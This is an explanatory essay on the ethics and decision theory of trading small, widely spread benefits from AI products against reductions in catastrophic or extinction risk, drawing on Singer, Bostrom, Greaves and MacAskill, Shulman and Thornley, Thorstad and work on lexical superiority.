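# Weighing modest gains from AI against lower catastrophic risk when the values resist comparison

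## The choice, the terms and a worked example

AI companies, governments and research groups can put staff, money and computing power into products that make many lives slightly easier, such as software that saves its users an hour of paperwork. They can also use those resources to lower the chance of a catastrophe, meaning deaths or losses on a global scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. Resources used for one task are not available for the other. Several moral views rank grave harms above lesser goods, or give grave harms extra weight, and so seem to support moving resources from products to safety. Whether they do depends on how much each task would achieve, how likely it is to succeed, and whether anyone can compare the two results at all.

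A modest gain is a likely benefit that is small for each person who receives it, however many people do. The total can be huge even though no one would notice much, and much of the philosophical dispute starts from this difference between the total and what each person gets.

### Two forms of the choice

In the allocation form, the same effort can either produce a benefit or lower a risk, and the benefit itself is harmless. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, study a society deciding how to spend its money. They compare insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000 on average, with work that improves humanity's prospects over the very long run, including work to reduce the risk of extinction. Saving a life is more than a modest gain, but the choice has the same structure. Bednets do not make extinction more likely, so buying them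 would be a mistake only if the money could have done more good elsewhere.

In the package deal, accepting the benefit means accepting the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under the threat of extinction from AI, gives an example. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity.) Advanced AI is the source of both the faster growth and the possible takeover that ends in extinction, so a planner who refuses the risk also gives up the faster growth.

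In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assesses the package deal by its effect on life expectancy. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) they would have about 1,400, because medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he warns in a note to the paper's online version that other important factors bear on which timeline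 is best all things considered.

Bostrom compares the launch to dangerous heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. The comparison fits the package deal but not the allocation problem, where nobody needs to accept the danger to get the benefit. Even for the package deal it is imperfect, since a patient consents to an operation and most of humanity has no say in a launch. A developer with an allocation problem can lower the risk by moving engineers to safety work, which only delays the harmless product. But moving even half the engineers may change little for a developer with a package deal if it still releases the dangerous system on the same day. Real developers can face both problems at once, which makes it easy to argue for one remedy with reasons that apply only to the other.

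### Expected value, and what it leaves open

The standard way to compare uncertain options is by expected value: take each possible outcome of an option, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols, for an option A with possible outcomes o,

EV(A) = Σ P(o given A) × V(o).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected value with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a value of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home means either getting wet, with a value of 0, or staying dry with free hands, with a value of 10. Taking the umbrella is the better choice because its expected value is 5, while leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

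If the outcomes keep the same order but their values change to 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The decision therefore depends on how far apart the values are as well as their order. Nearly everyone agrees that a billion deaths are worse than a billion lost hours, but that ranking does not settle whether a one-in-a-million chance of the deaths is worse than certainly losing the hours. To settle that, one has to know how much worse the deaths are, or have a reason to think the amount makes no difference.

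Expected value in this sense ranks options as better or worse, which is separate from what a person or company ought to do. Suppose a team has promised its customers a time-saving feature by a certain date. The team could agree that safety work would do more good and still think they must keep their word. Philosophers call a rule such as the duty to keep promises a constraint. They call a permission to do less than the best, for the sake of one's own projects or family, a prerogative.

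Greaves and MacAskill distinguish "axiological" claims, which are about value, from "deontic" claims, which are about duty, and they need a further argument to get from the first to the second. That argument relies heavily on the Stakes Principle, which says that when enough value is at stake, constraints and prerogatives become insignificant and one ought simply to do what is best. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, holds that there are strong grounds for rejecting this principle. Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, argues that it also creates a related difficulty for people who deny that the small claims of many individuals add up without limit. Either objection could succeed without changing how the options rank by value. A calculation that favours safety work is therefore evidence about what would be better, but anyone defending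 a duty to do that work also needs an argument from value to duty.

### The level of a risk and the change in it

Deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk requires estimates of both the level of the risk and how far the spending would lower it. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, gives both. They combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and put the chance that one of these kills at least five billion people in the next decade at about 1.85%. For the average US citizen, that means about a 1% chance of dying in such an event, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then consider a ten-year programme of pandemic defences, steps against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They claim that it would cost less than $400 billion and lower the probability of catastrophe by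 at least 0.1 percentage points. To illustrate this reduction, they imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and say the programme would prevent a catastrophe that decade in at least one of every thousand.

Their calculation of benefits counts only the change in risk, not the 1% starting level, so a project that leaves a 10% risk at 10% has no benefit. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life (the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses), discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion, well above the cost. The starting level does limit how much risk can be removed, and a high level may suggest that cheap reductions are still available.

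The change in risk is also less well supported than the level. The level is based on forecasts and expert surveys, however reliable those are. The 0.1-point change is based on Shulman and Thornley's judgement that one world in a thousand is a low bar, and they consider 0.5 points a better estimate. A fivefold gap between a cautious figure and a best guess is not unusual in this field, and it would be easy to find a sceptic whose figure was lower than both.

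A stated change in risk can still be ambiguous. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a "20% reduction" may be relative, as when a risk falls from 10% to 8%, or absolute, as when it falls from 30% to 10%. He also distinguishes the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over many. If the risk in each century is r, the risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows unless r is tiny. Bostrom had argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, assuming Earth could hold 10^16 future lives over a billion years. Thorstad replies that the cut has to apply to the cumulative risk. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to fall to about two in a million. Many people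 who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so on their estimates the cut Bostrom describes would require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

Thorstad's correction most strongly affects arguments about the remote future. It has little effect on a calculation that counts only the years living people stand to lose.

### One hour each, or a small cut in a large risk

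An invented example makes it possible to try different moral views on the same numbers. A team must choose between two projects. It can save one hour each for 100 million people, and for simplicity this result is certain. A year has 8,760 hours, so the project saves about 11,400 person-years. Alternatively, the team can lower the probability of a catastrophe that would kill one billion people who have 40 years left each. That puts 40 billion life-years at stake. (The 40 years are the one realistic ingredient: Bostrom reaches the same round figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73.)

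The risk project lowers the probability of the catastrophe by either 1 in 10,000 (the large cut) or 1 in a million (the small cut). These are absolute reductions, so a fall from 10% to 9.99% and a fall from 0.01% to zero are both large cuts. If an hour saved counts the same as an hour of life, the results are as follows.

| Option | Expected deaths averted | Life-years, in expectation | Compared with the saved hours |
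|---|---|---|---|
| One hour each for 100 million people | 0 | 11,400 | 1 to 1 |
| Large cut (1 in 10,000) | 100,000 | 4,000,000 | about 350 to 1 |
| Small cut (1 in a million) | 1,000 | 40,000 | about 3.5 to 1 |
| Break-even cut (about 3 in 10 million) | about 285 | 11,400 | 1 to 1 |

The break-even cut in the probability of the catastrophe is the 11,400 person-years divided by the 40 billion life-years at stake, or about 3 in 10 million. The risk project has a higher expected value than the saved hours only if it cuts the probability by more than that. The same threshold applies to a product that saves the hours but makes the catastrophe more likely. If it adds more than about 3 in 10 million to the probability, it does more expected harm than good on this count.

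Scaling Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures in proportion puts the cost of the large cut at about $40 billion and the small one at about $400 million. This is only a rough guide, because their catastrophe is at least five times as deadly as the one here and the first dollars presumably achieve more than the last. Still, the large cut looks like the work of a national programme rather than a single team. For most teams, the small cut or something below it is more realistic, and at that size the comparison is close.

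### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The table has a single unit for hours saved and years lost. Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, once made the same conversion in earnest, or half in earnest. According to Gamepressure's *It's a matter of life and death*, he wanted the engineer Larry Kenyon to make the Macintosh start ten seconds faster, and multiplied the ten seconds by five million users to get 50 million seconds a day, "probably dozens of lifetimes" over a year. In an account by another member of the Macintosh team, which MacTrast reprints from the site Folklore.org, Jobs concluded that the faster start would save a dozen lives, and the team found the pitch rather funny. (The total is about 580 years, so nearer eight lifetimes than dozens.)

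A computer that starts ten seconds faster doesn't lengthen anyone's life, but lets the user spend those seconds on something better than waiting. Counting a saved hour as a whole hour of life is generous to the modest gain. If the improvement is worth half an hour of life, the two ratios double, to 700 and 7. However, the time saved is all waking time, while 40 years of life include the nights. Counting only 16 waking hours a day lowers the original ratios to about 230 and 2.3. All of these adjustments assume that some exchange rate exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, and notes that assigning numbers forces the comparison anyway. Saved time and early death may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement, or a death may outweigh any number of saved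 hours.

The table also adds gains and losses across people. In the table, an hour each for 100 million people counts as 11,400 years of life, although each of them gains only an hour and anyone who dies in the catastrophe loses 40 years. This is partly a measurement problem. If value is just the satisfaction of each person's preferences, Alice's and Bob's preferences don't determine how her gain compares in size with his. There is also a moral problem, which would remain even if we could measure gains perfectly. Some philosophers deny that small benefits to many people add up to something that can compete with a life.

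Finally, the table treats the probabilities as known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four main challenges to expected utility theory, along with incommensurable goods, infinite or unbounded value, and aversion to risk. Nobody has observed how often global catastrophes occur in worlds with and without a given safety project, so a figure such as 1 in a million is a judgement. How much this matters depends on the margin between the options. If the team has overestimated its effect by a factor of five, the large cut is still worth 70 times as much as the saved hours, but the small cut is worth only 0.7 times as much, which makes the time-saving product the better choice.

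## Singer's rescue principle and what it requires of scarce effort

The best-known argument that preventing terrible outcomes is a duty, and not just a better choice, is about famine. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) in November 1971, after civil war and a cyclone, on top of constant poverty, had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of Concorde's development costs already exceeded £275 million. Since Concorde's main attraction was that it saved passengers a few hours, Singer was already comparing a modest gain with a grave harm.

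### The argument and its two versions

Singer begins with the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His next premise has a strong and a moderate version. The strong version is that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". The moderate version is that they ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Affluent people can prevent suffering and death by giving to relief funds, and some of what they would otherwise buy, such as new clothes to look well-dressed, is morally insignificant. Singer concludes that they have a duty to give that money away.

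Singer gives the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the death of a child is very bad. He adds that the duty is just as strong if the child is ten thousand miles away, or if other people could help and don't. He believes the strong principle is correct, and that it requires people to give until giving more would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. He includes the moderate principle to show that even readers who reject this extreme would have to change how they live.

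The study guide *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* stresses that Singer's argument does not assume utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Singer also counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a sacrifice of comparable importance. A team that has promised its customers a time-saving feature could therefore accept his principle and still keep the promise, if breaking it would be wrong in itself.

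### Why neither version is a lexical ranking

Under lexical priority, no amount of a lower good can outweigh any loss of a higher one. Singer's strong principle allows such outweighing. Timmerman's *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015) quotes a later book in which Singer gives an example of a sacrifice nearly as important as a child's life: giving away so much that you cannot afford an adequate education for your own children. If lives ranked lexically above schooling, losing an education could never excuse anyone from saving a life.

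The moderate principle looks more like a ranking because it sorts sacrifices into significant and insignificant ones. But it does not require a significant sacrifice even to prevent a much larger harm, whereas a lexical ranking would still favour preventing the harm. The sorting also relies on comparison, since the study guide treats the loss of a suit worth several thousand dollars as insignificant compared with a child's life. The principle would come close to a lexical ranking only if insignificant losses could never add up to a significant one. The study guide suggests they can, because giving up one second of life is trivial but giving up enough seconds means giving up an entire life.

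### Two meanings of "comparable"

"Comparable" can mean similar in size, as in "comparable salaries", or capable of being compared. The difference matters if some sacrifices are incomparable with the harm, meaning neither more, less nor equally important. Suppose someone can prevent a death only by burning the only record of a dead language, and that burning the record is incomparable with the death.

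If "comparable" means "as important", Singer's principle, read literally, requires the rescuer to burn the record, because the record isn't as important as the death. But the principle is convincing at the pond because the sacrifice is clearly smaller than the harm, and nobody has shown that here. Without that reason to support the literal reading, the principle gives no clear verdict.

If "comparable" meant "capable of comparison", Singer's principle would have absurd results. Muddy clothes would excuse the passer-by from saving the child, because anyone can compare them with a death. The record could never count as a reason against the rescue, no matter how precious it was. Singer doesn't mean this, since he explains the term as "comparable in significance".

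One repair is to limit the duty to cases where the sacrifice is clearly less important than the harm. This gives the right answer in the pond case, but the principle then creates no duty for anyone who thinks saved time and early death are incomparable. Singer does not say how to weigh one against the other. In a postscript, he responds to the philosopher John Arthur, who had pressed him on what "moral significance" means. Singer writes that a full account would require a complete ethical theory, so he let readers apply their own view, within limits. He concedes that the moderate principle is too weak, because it makes the duty too easy to avoid.

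### The principle applied to the saved hours

In the worked example, a team that chooses the risk project gives up the saved hours to lower the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 (the large cut) or 1 in a million (the small cut). We assume for now that lowering a probability counts as preventing something bad.

With the large cut, the sacrifice is about 1/350 of the expected harm, which is far too small to be comparable. With the small cut, it is more than a quarter. That is still less important than the harm, so Singer's original wording of the strong principle favours the risk project. His later wording is "nearly as important", and people could reasonably disagree about whether more than a quarter meets that standard.

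What the moderate principle requires depends on whether 100 million lost hours are morally significant. No one loses more than one hour, but the total equals the remaining lifetimes of about 285 people with 40 years left to live.

| Version of the principle | Large cut | Small cut |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, "as important" | Duty to choose the risk project | Duty, by a narrow margin |
| Strong, "nearly as important" | Duty | Doubtful |
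| Moderate, hours added together | No duty follows | No duty follows |
| Moderate, each hour taken separately | Duty | Duty |

Whether the moderate principle requires the risk project depends on whether the hours lost by many people add up to a morally significant loss. If they do, the principle doesn't require the project even when it does 350 times as much good. If they don't, the principle requires it even for a cut in risk far below the break-even point. Singer offered this version as the one that almost nobody could deny, but it is of little use here until that question is settled.

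The original wording favours the risk project in one respect, because it requires people only to prevent what is bad, not to promote what is good. A revised edition extends the principle to both. Under the original wording, nobody has a duty to build a product that merely makes life more convenient, and the saved hours matter only as something the team might have to sacrifice.

### From a pond to a probability

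In Singer's pond case, the rescuer knows that wading in will save the child. The study guide considers a passer-by who can't tell whether the child is drowning or playing, and argues that the duty can still hold if the chance of helping is high enough relative to the cost. If the chance were one in a million and each attempt ruined $200 worth of clothes, passers-by would ruin $200 million worth on average for every child saved, and few people would call that a duty. The small cut in catastrophic risk has the same one-in-a-million chance of helping but protects a billion people, so it averts 1,000 deaths in expectation. Its rough cost, scaled from Shulman and Thornley's figures, is $400 million, or $400,000 per life. A low probability therefore weakens the duty in proportion, but a large number of potential victims can restore much of it. Whether this reasoning holds for vanishingly small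 probabilities is a separate dispute.

The same arithmetic is awkward for anyone who wants the rescue principle to single out catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for bednets was about $4,000 per life, a hundredth of the cost. Even with Shulman and Thornley's own catastrophe, which kills at least five billion people, their programme could cost up to $80,000 per life saved worldwide, or 20 times as much as bednets. If only present lives count, a team that gives up its product because of Singer's argument might do better to fund malaria prevention. (An AI team's skills could be worth far more in safety research than its money is worth elsewhere, which would narrow the gap.)

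The victims of a future catastrophe are also unknown, but this matters much less, since most donors never learn the names of the people they help either. Singer accepts that distance can make it harder to judge what people need, but that is a reason to lower the estimate of how much good the effort will do. The study guide adds that ignoring a visible child shows a greater lack of concern, and so deserves more blame, than neglecting distant suffering, even though the reasons to help are equally strong. Distance in time is more controversial. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save, though he acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this view out of hand. If he is right, the duty to avert a catastrophe is weaker the later the catastrophe would occur.

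A developer of dangerous AI has a stronger duty than the passer-by. Someone who pushed the child into the pond can't refuse to help because of the cost of a new suit. Even philosophers who think people have a duty not to harm others but no duty to help them must agree with that. Their view would let a passer-by who didn't push the child walk on, which most people find monstrous. A company whose own system creates the danger is closer to the person who pushed the child, so its safety work is partly a matter of not doing harm. The remedy may then be to stop building the system, and moving a few engineers to safety research would not fulfill the duty. A company whose product is harmless has only the ordinary duty of rescue.

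Singer holds that a person's duty to help depends on what others actually do. He rejects the argument that nobody need give more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough, since not everyone will give it. The same reasoning can lower the demand. If governments and rival companies are already paying for a safety project, one more team may change the probability of catastrophe very little, and the team's duty is only to bring about that small change.

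The pond case is also an emergency, and some people think emergencies have their own rules. The study guide describes Sterri and Moen's proposal that rescue is a kind of informal insurance, in which everyone agrees to help in rare disasters because anyone might need help. Critics object that this leaves out people who can't return the favour, including future generations, and gives the wrong reason for saving a child. The proposal fits a global catastrophe fairly well for living people, since they share the risk and all have an interest in lowering it.

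### Repeated rescue and the cost to the rescuer

Most people come across a drowning child at most once, but there is always another stranger whose life a donation could save. Timmerman argues that this difference undermines Singer's pond analogy. He imagines Unlucky Lisa, who passes hundreds of ponds on the way to her bank, each with a child who will drown unless she helps. Each rescue takes five minutes, and hackers take $200 from her account every five minutes until she reaches the bank. This happens every day for the rest of her life.

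Under the strong principle, Lisa would have to give up her house, her car and her books and never replace them. Timmerman thinks morality allows her to stop the hackers in time to visit the theatre at least once in the next 80 years. One permitted visit is enough to refute the principle, because a play is not nearly as important as a child's life.

A committed utilitarian can say that Lisa must keep rescuing. Timmerman answers that Singer wanted to persuade non-utilitarians using beliefs they already hold. Singer's defenders also can't dismiss the intuition about Lisa as unreliable without casting the same doubt on the intuition about the single child. This seems right as a reply to the strong principle, but the moderate principle can be defended against it. The study guide suggests judging each sacrifice as part of the pattern it belongs to. A lifetime without friends or the theatre is a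 significant loss even though one missed evening isn't, so Lisa may keep much of her life. She might still have to cut back on hobbies where half the time and money would give her most of the enjoyment.

Theron Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* builds such limits into the theory. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which help make an act a duty, from permitting reasons, which help make it permissible without making it a duty. A rescuer's sacrifice can be a permitting reason not to help, and the sacrifices a person makes over a lifetime of helping can strengthen that reason. Lisa could then have a duty to make her first rescue but not her thousandth.

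All these limits protect the rescuer's own interests. The engineers in the worked example presumably earn the same salary and work the same hours on either project, while the 100 million users go without. An engineer who loves the product would give something up by leaving it, and the company may lose revenue. But permission to favour one's own interests does not extend to favouring one group of strangers over another. Lisa could reasonably ask for an evening off, but she would have a much weaker case for spending it handing out towels instead of saving drowning children.

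Singer's principle doesn't settle the matter in favour of safety work. Much of the force of his essay comes from the contrast between a starving person and a new outfit, but a product that helps 100 million strangers isn't a luxury for the team. When Singer faces a choice between two ways of doing good, he asks which is more effective. To critics who said that famine relief only postpones starvation unless population growth slows, he replied that they should support population control. He also noted that a country giving away 40% of its national income might shrink its economy so much that it ended up giving less than if it had given 25%. Similarly, an AI company that pays for safety research out of product revenue could end up funding less of it by diverting too much from its products.

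### From famine to extinction

According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, Singer's essay inspired Toby Ord and William MacAskill to found the organisation, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. MacAskill later became a leading advocate of work on the very long-term future. Singer took up the subject himself in 2013 in *Preventing Human Extinction*, written with Beckstead and Wage. They put the odds of an extinction-sized asteroid hitting Earth this century at around one in a million, and mention engineered diseases and nuclear war among the other threats. They first ask whether people can do anything about the risk, and then how bad extinction would be.

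Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety 'Rather Speculative Long-Termism'?* (2019) quotes Singer as saying that effective altruism, the movement he helped inspire, was arguably putting too many resources into speculative work on the long term. He was happy for some people to fund AI safety but didn't think it was worth investing in on a large scale, because other work had a better payoff. A person can believe that preventing extinction matters enormously and still doubt, without contradiction, that a particular kind of spending does much to prevent it.

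The most thorough extension of the argument is by Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*. He observes that philosophers writing on the demands of helping others, Garrett Cullity among them, have typically had in mind transfers from the wealthy to poorer people alive today. If future lives count, he argues, those demands look very different, because the usual limits on sacrifice stop working. One such limit lets each person i give their own well-being k times the weight of anyone else's. An act is then a duty only if it maximises

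V_i = u_i + (1/k) Σ u_j,

where u_i is the person's own well-being and the sum covers everyone else. In the worked example this works well enough. The small cut averts 1,000 deaths in expectation, so a person with k above 1,000 has no duty to die for it.

Mogensen instead uses Bostrom's estimate for the far future, under which cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. A person then escapes the duty to die for a slightly larger cut only if k is above 100 million. On more generous estimates of the future, k might have to exceed 10^20. But someone with a k that high would have no duty to accept even a one-in-100-billion chance of death to save a billion people for certain, which Mogensen finds incredible. Thorstad's correction for cumulative risk also applies to these figures.

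Elizabeth Ashford had defended utilitarianism by blaming its extreme demands on the state of the world, which she called a constant emergency. Mogensen replies with a simple growth model in which everyone in a generation is equally rich. With a 4% return on capital, a 0.1% chance of extinction per period and a standard assumption about how fast extra consumption loses value, the best policy for all generations together is to save about 97.5% of output. The demand is extreme even though nobody in the model is poor. (Economists dispute the model's assumptions, but the rate could fall a long way and still seem excessive.)

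How far Singer's argument supports reducing catastrophic risk depends on whose losses count. His first premise, that suffering and death are bad, clearly covers a catastrophe that kills a billion living people. But people who would never be born after an extinction neither suffer nor die, so including them requires a further premise, either that their absence is itself bad or that people have a duty to create good lives. Greaves and MacAskill believe that any plausible non-utilitarian theory implies a duty to prioritise the far future. Mogensen is less sure, and argues that waiting to conceive a child who would have a better life may be the better choice without being a duty. Singer's argument can support less of the expected value of preventing a catastrophe when more of that value comes from people who don't yet exist.

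## Ranking some harms above any number of lesser ones

Under Singer's principle, a large enough sacrifice excuses someone from preventing a death. Many people hold the stronger conviction that no number of saved hours could make up for even one person's death. This ranking gives lives lexical priority over hours. To set aside questions about risk, we assume for now that the team knows exactly how many lives and hours each project would save.

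### How a lexical ranking works

The name comes from the dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its place only among words that share a first letter. A moral ranking can work the same way if we describe each outcome by a pair of numbers, with the graver matter first. Then (x₁, y₁) is better than (x₂, y₂) if x₁ > x₂, or if x₁ = x₂ and y₁ > y₂.

In an introduction to these views, Knutsson (2016) gives an example that represents each outcome as a pair of negative numbers, the first for grave harms and the second for minor ones. The outcome (−2, −4) is worse than (−1, −5) because two grave harms are worse than one. The minor harms matter only if the grave ones are equal, so (−1, −5) is worse than (−1, −4).

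In the worked example, the pair can be lives saved and hours saved. Saving one life scores (1, 0), and saving an hour each for 100 million people scores (0, 100,000,000). Saving the life ranks higher, and would still rank higher if the other project saved 10^20 hours. This ranking doesn't require converting hours into lives, which will appeal to anyone who found that conversion absurd.

The drawback is that the second number almost never matters. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) puts principles of justice in a lexical order, so that a society must secure equal liberty before it turns to economic inequality. Rawls warns that the later principles will never come into play unless people can fully satisfy the earlier ones. A society may be able to fully satisfy equal liberty, but there is always another life to save, so a team that gave saving lives lexical priority would never build anything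 just because it was convenient. Rawls admits that a lexical order seems "to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment". He thinks it can't be strictly correct in general, though it may be a useful approximation in special conditions.

### Where the idea comes from

*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) traces the idea back at least to Francis Hutcheson in the 18th century. John Stuart Mill later argued that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other. In the 1980s, James Griffin claimed that fifty years at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years that are barely worth living. Derek Parfit compared a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. He thought the century would be better for him, even though every day of the eternity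 would be worth living.

Parfit wanted to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. If value adds up, then for any population of very happy people there is a better one in which a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. This no longer follows if the best things in life outrank any amount of lesser goods, such as muzak and potatoes.

These examples only indirectly support ranking deaths above saved hours. Most are about what makes one person's life go well, so they don't involve trading one person's death for other people's comfort. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that a lexical ranking can hold within a life and fail between lives, or the reverse.

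Suffering-focused writers, who give priority to preventing severe suffering, apply the idea to harms. Knutsson finds it plausible that no amount of mild discomfort could be as bad as certain extreme kinds of torture, and that some harms are too bad for any amount of good to counterbalance. Jamie Mayerfeld, whom he cites, thinks that the lifelong bliss of any number of people could not counterbalance the lifelong torture of one person.

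Ranking some harms above any number of lesser ones applies to the saved hours only if an hour of paperwork is a small harm. If the free hour counts as a pleasure instead, the team needs the stronger claim that grave harms outrank goods. Someone can also put torture at the top of the ranking without putting death there, because a quick death may involve little suffering.

### Any amount, or only enough

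Enough of a lesser good can usually match a greater one. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would presumably change their mind if the Copenhagen trip were long enough. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define two ways this can fail. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other.

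*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) applies the same definitions to harms. If deaths outrank lost hours in the strong sense, one death is worse than any number of lost hours. If deaths outrank lost hours only in the weak sense, some number of deaths, perhaps a million, is worse than any number of lost hours, but enough lost hours could still be worse than one death. Griffin's and Parfit's examples need only the weak claim, because they rank fifty or a hundred excellent years, not one excellent minute, above any amount of a lesser good.

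The weak claim suits people who worry about catastrophes in particular, because it lets a billion deaths outrank any amount of convenience without implying that a single death does too. But it settles fewer cases. If the threshold is a million deaths, the claim doesn't settle whether to save 1,000 lives or 100 million hours.

Lost hours could outweigh one death but never a million deaths, though this may seem odd. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain how this is possible with a deliberately artificial example about goods that works equally well for harms. Suppose one grave harm has a badness of 5, one middling harm 3 and one mild harm 2, and each further case of the same harm adds half as much as the one before.

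| Harm | One victim | Two victims | Three victims | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Middling | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Mild | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One grave harm is worse than any number of mild ones, because the mild harms never add up to 4. But three middling harms are worse than one grave harm, and three mild harms are worse than one middling harm. So strong superiority can hold between the top and bottom of a scale without holding between neighbouring levels, and this doesn't require any harm to be infinitely bad.

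However, the tenth victim of the mild harm adds only about 0.004 to the total, despite suffering as much as the first. Halving the weight of each further victim is extreme, but any rule of this kind must eventually count extra victims for almost nothing. Vinding suggests that the total badness of mildly bad lives might level off in this way as their number grows, while that of extremely bad lives does not. A similar rule for deaths would let the billionth death count as much as the first, but the billionth person to lose an hour would still count for almost nothing.

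The weak claim also conflicts with a simple assumption about swapping one harm for another. Suppose k lost hours are at least as bad as one death. If replacing a death with k lost hours always leaves things at least as bad, then replacing two deaths one at a time shows that 2k lost hours are at least as bad as two deaths. The same reasoning applies to any number of deaths, so no number of deaths is worse than every number of lost hours.

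Karsten Klint Jensen had already proved a version of this result. In *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, Cato (2026) proves it from the weaker assumption that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good always leaves the whole at least as good. Anyone who says that enough lost hours can outweigh one death, but that no number can outweigh a million deaths, must reject this assumption or deny that outcomes have a complete, transitive ranking. If they reject the assumption, the comparison between one death and k lost hours would depend on how many other people had died or lost time, which is strange when the harms fall on unconnected strangers.

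### From forty years to an hour in small steps

The best-known objection to lexical rankings is the sequence argument, also called the spectrum argument. It moves from a grave harm to a trivial one in steps, each making the harm milder and the victims more numerous. The usual versions go from torture to a mild headache, but a version based on the worked example would use lost life. It starts with one person dying with 40 years left to live. At each step, the loss per person halves and the number of people triples.

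| Step | People who die early | Life lost by each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 years |
| 1 | 3 | 20 years |
| 2 | 9 | 10 years |
| 6 | 729 | 7.5 months |
| 12 | 531,441 | 3.6 days |
| 18 | about 387 million | 80 minutes |

It seems worse for three people to lose 20 years each than for one person to lose 40, and worse again for nine people to lose 10 each. If every such step, halving the loss and tripling the victims, makes things worse, then 387 million people dying 80 minutes early is worse than one person dying 40 years early. This relies on transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Smaller steps lead to much the same result. Shortening the loss by a tenth and adding a fifth more victims each time leads, after 121 steps, to about 3.8 billion people losing roughly an hour each.

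A defender of lexical priority has to reject some step in the sequence. They have to say that, at that step, a certain number of people losing a certain amount of life is worse than any number of people losing half as much.

Everyone in the table dies early, so the defender can't draw the line at death and must say how much life a death has to take away. The next step down from dying an hour early is spending an hour on paperwork, and few people would say that one death an hour early is worse than any amount of paperwork.

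The weak claim also faces this problem. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first item in a sequence is even weakly superior to the last, some item must be weakly superior to the next one. The proof assumes that every pair of outcomes can be ranked and that the ranking is transitive.

To see why, suppose a million deaths that each take 40 years of life are worse than any number of lost hours, and pick a harm in between, such as losing one year of life. If the million deaths are also worse than any number of lost years, there is a break between 40 years and one year. If they are not, some number of lost years is at least as bad as the million deaths and therefore worse than any number of lost hours, so there is a break between one year and one hour. Repeating the test on whichever range contains a break narrows the break down to two neighbouring harms.

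### Ways to stop the descent

One reply is to accept a sharp break and explain it. According to Knutsson, Justin Klocksiem puts the break between mere discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and genuine pain, such as a skinned knee. Erik Carlson argues that a very good life needs several kinds of good, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom. Adding more of one kind never produces such a life, so at some point a new kind must be added, which is not a small step. He concludes that a sequence argument begs the question if it assumes that every step is small.

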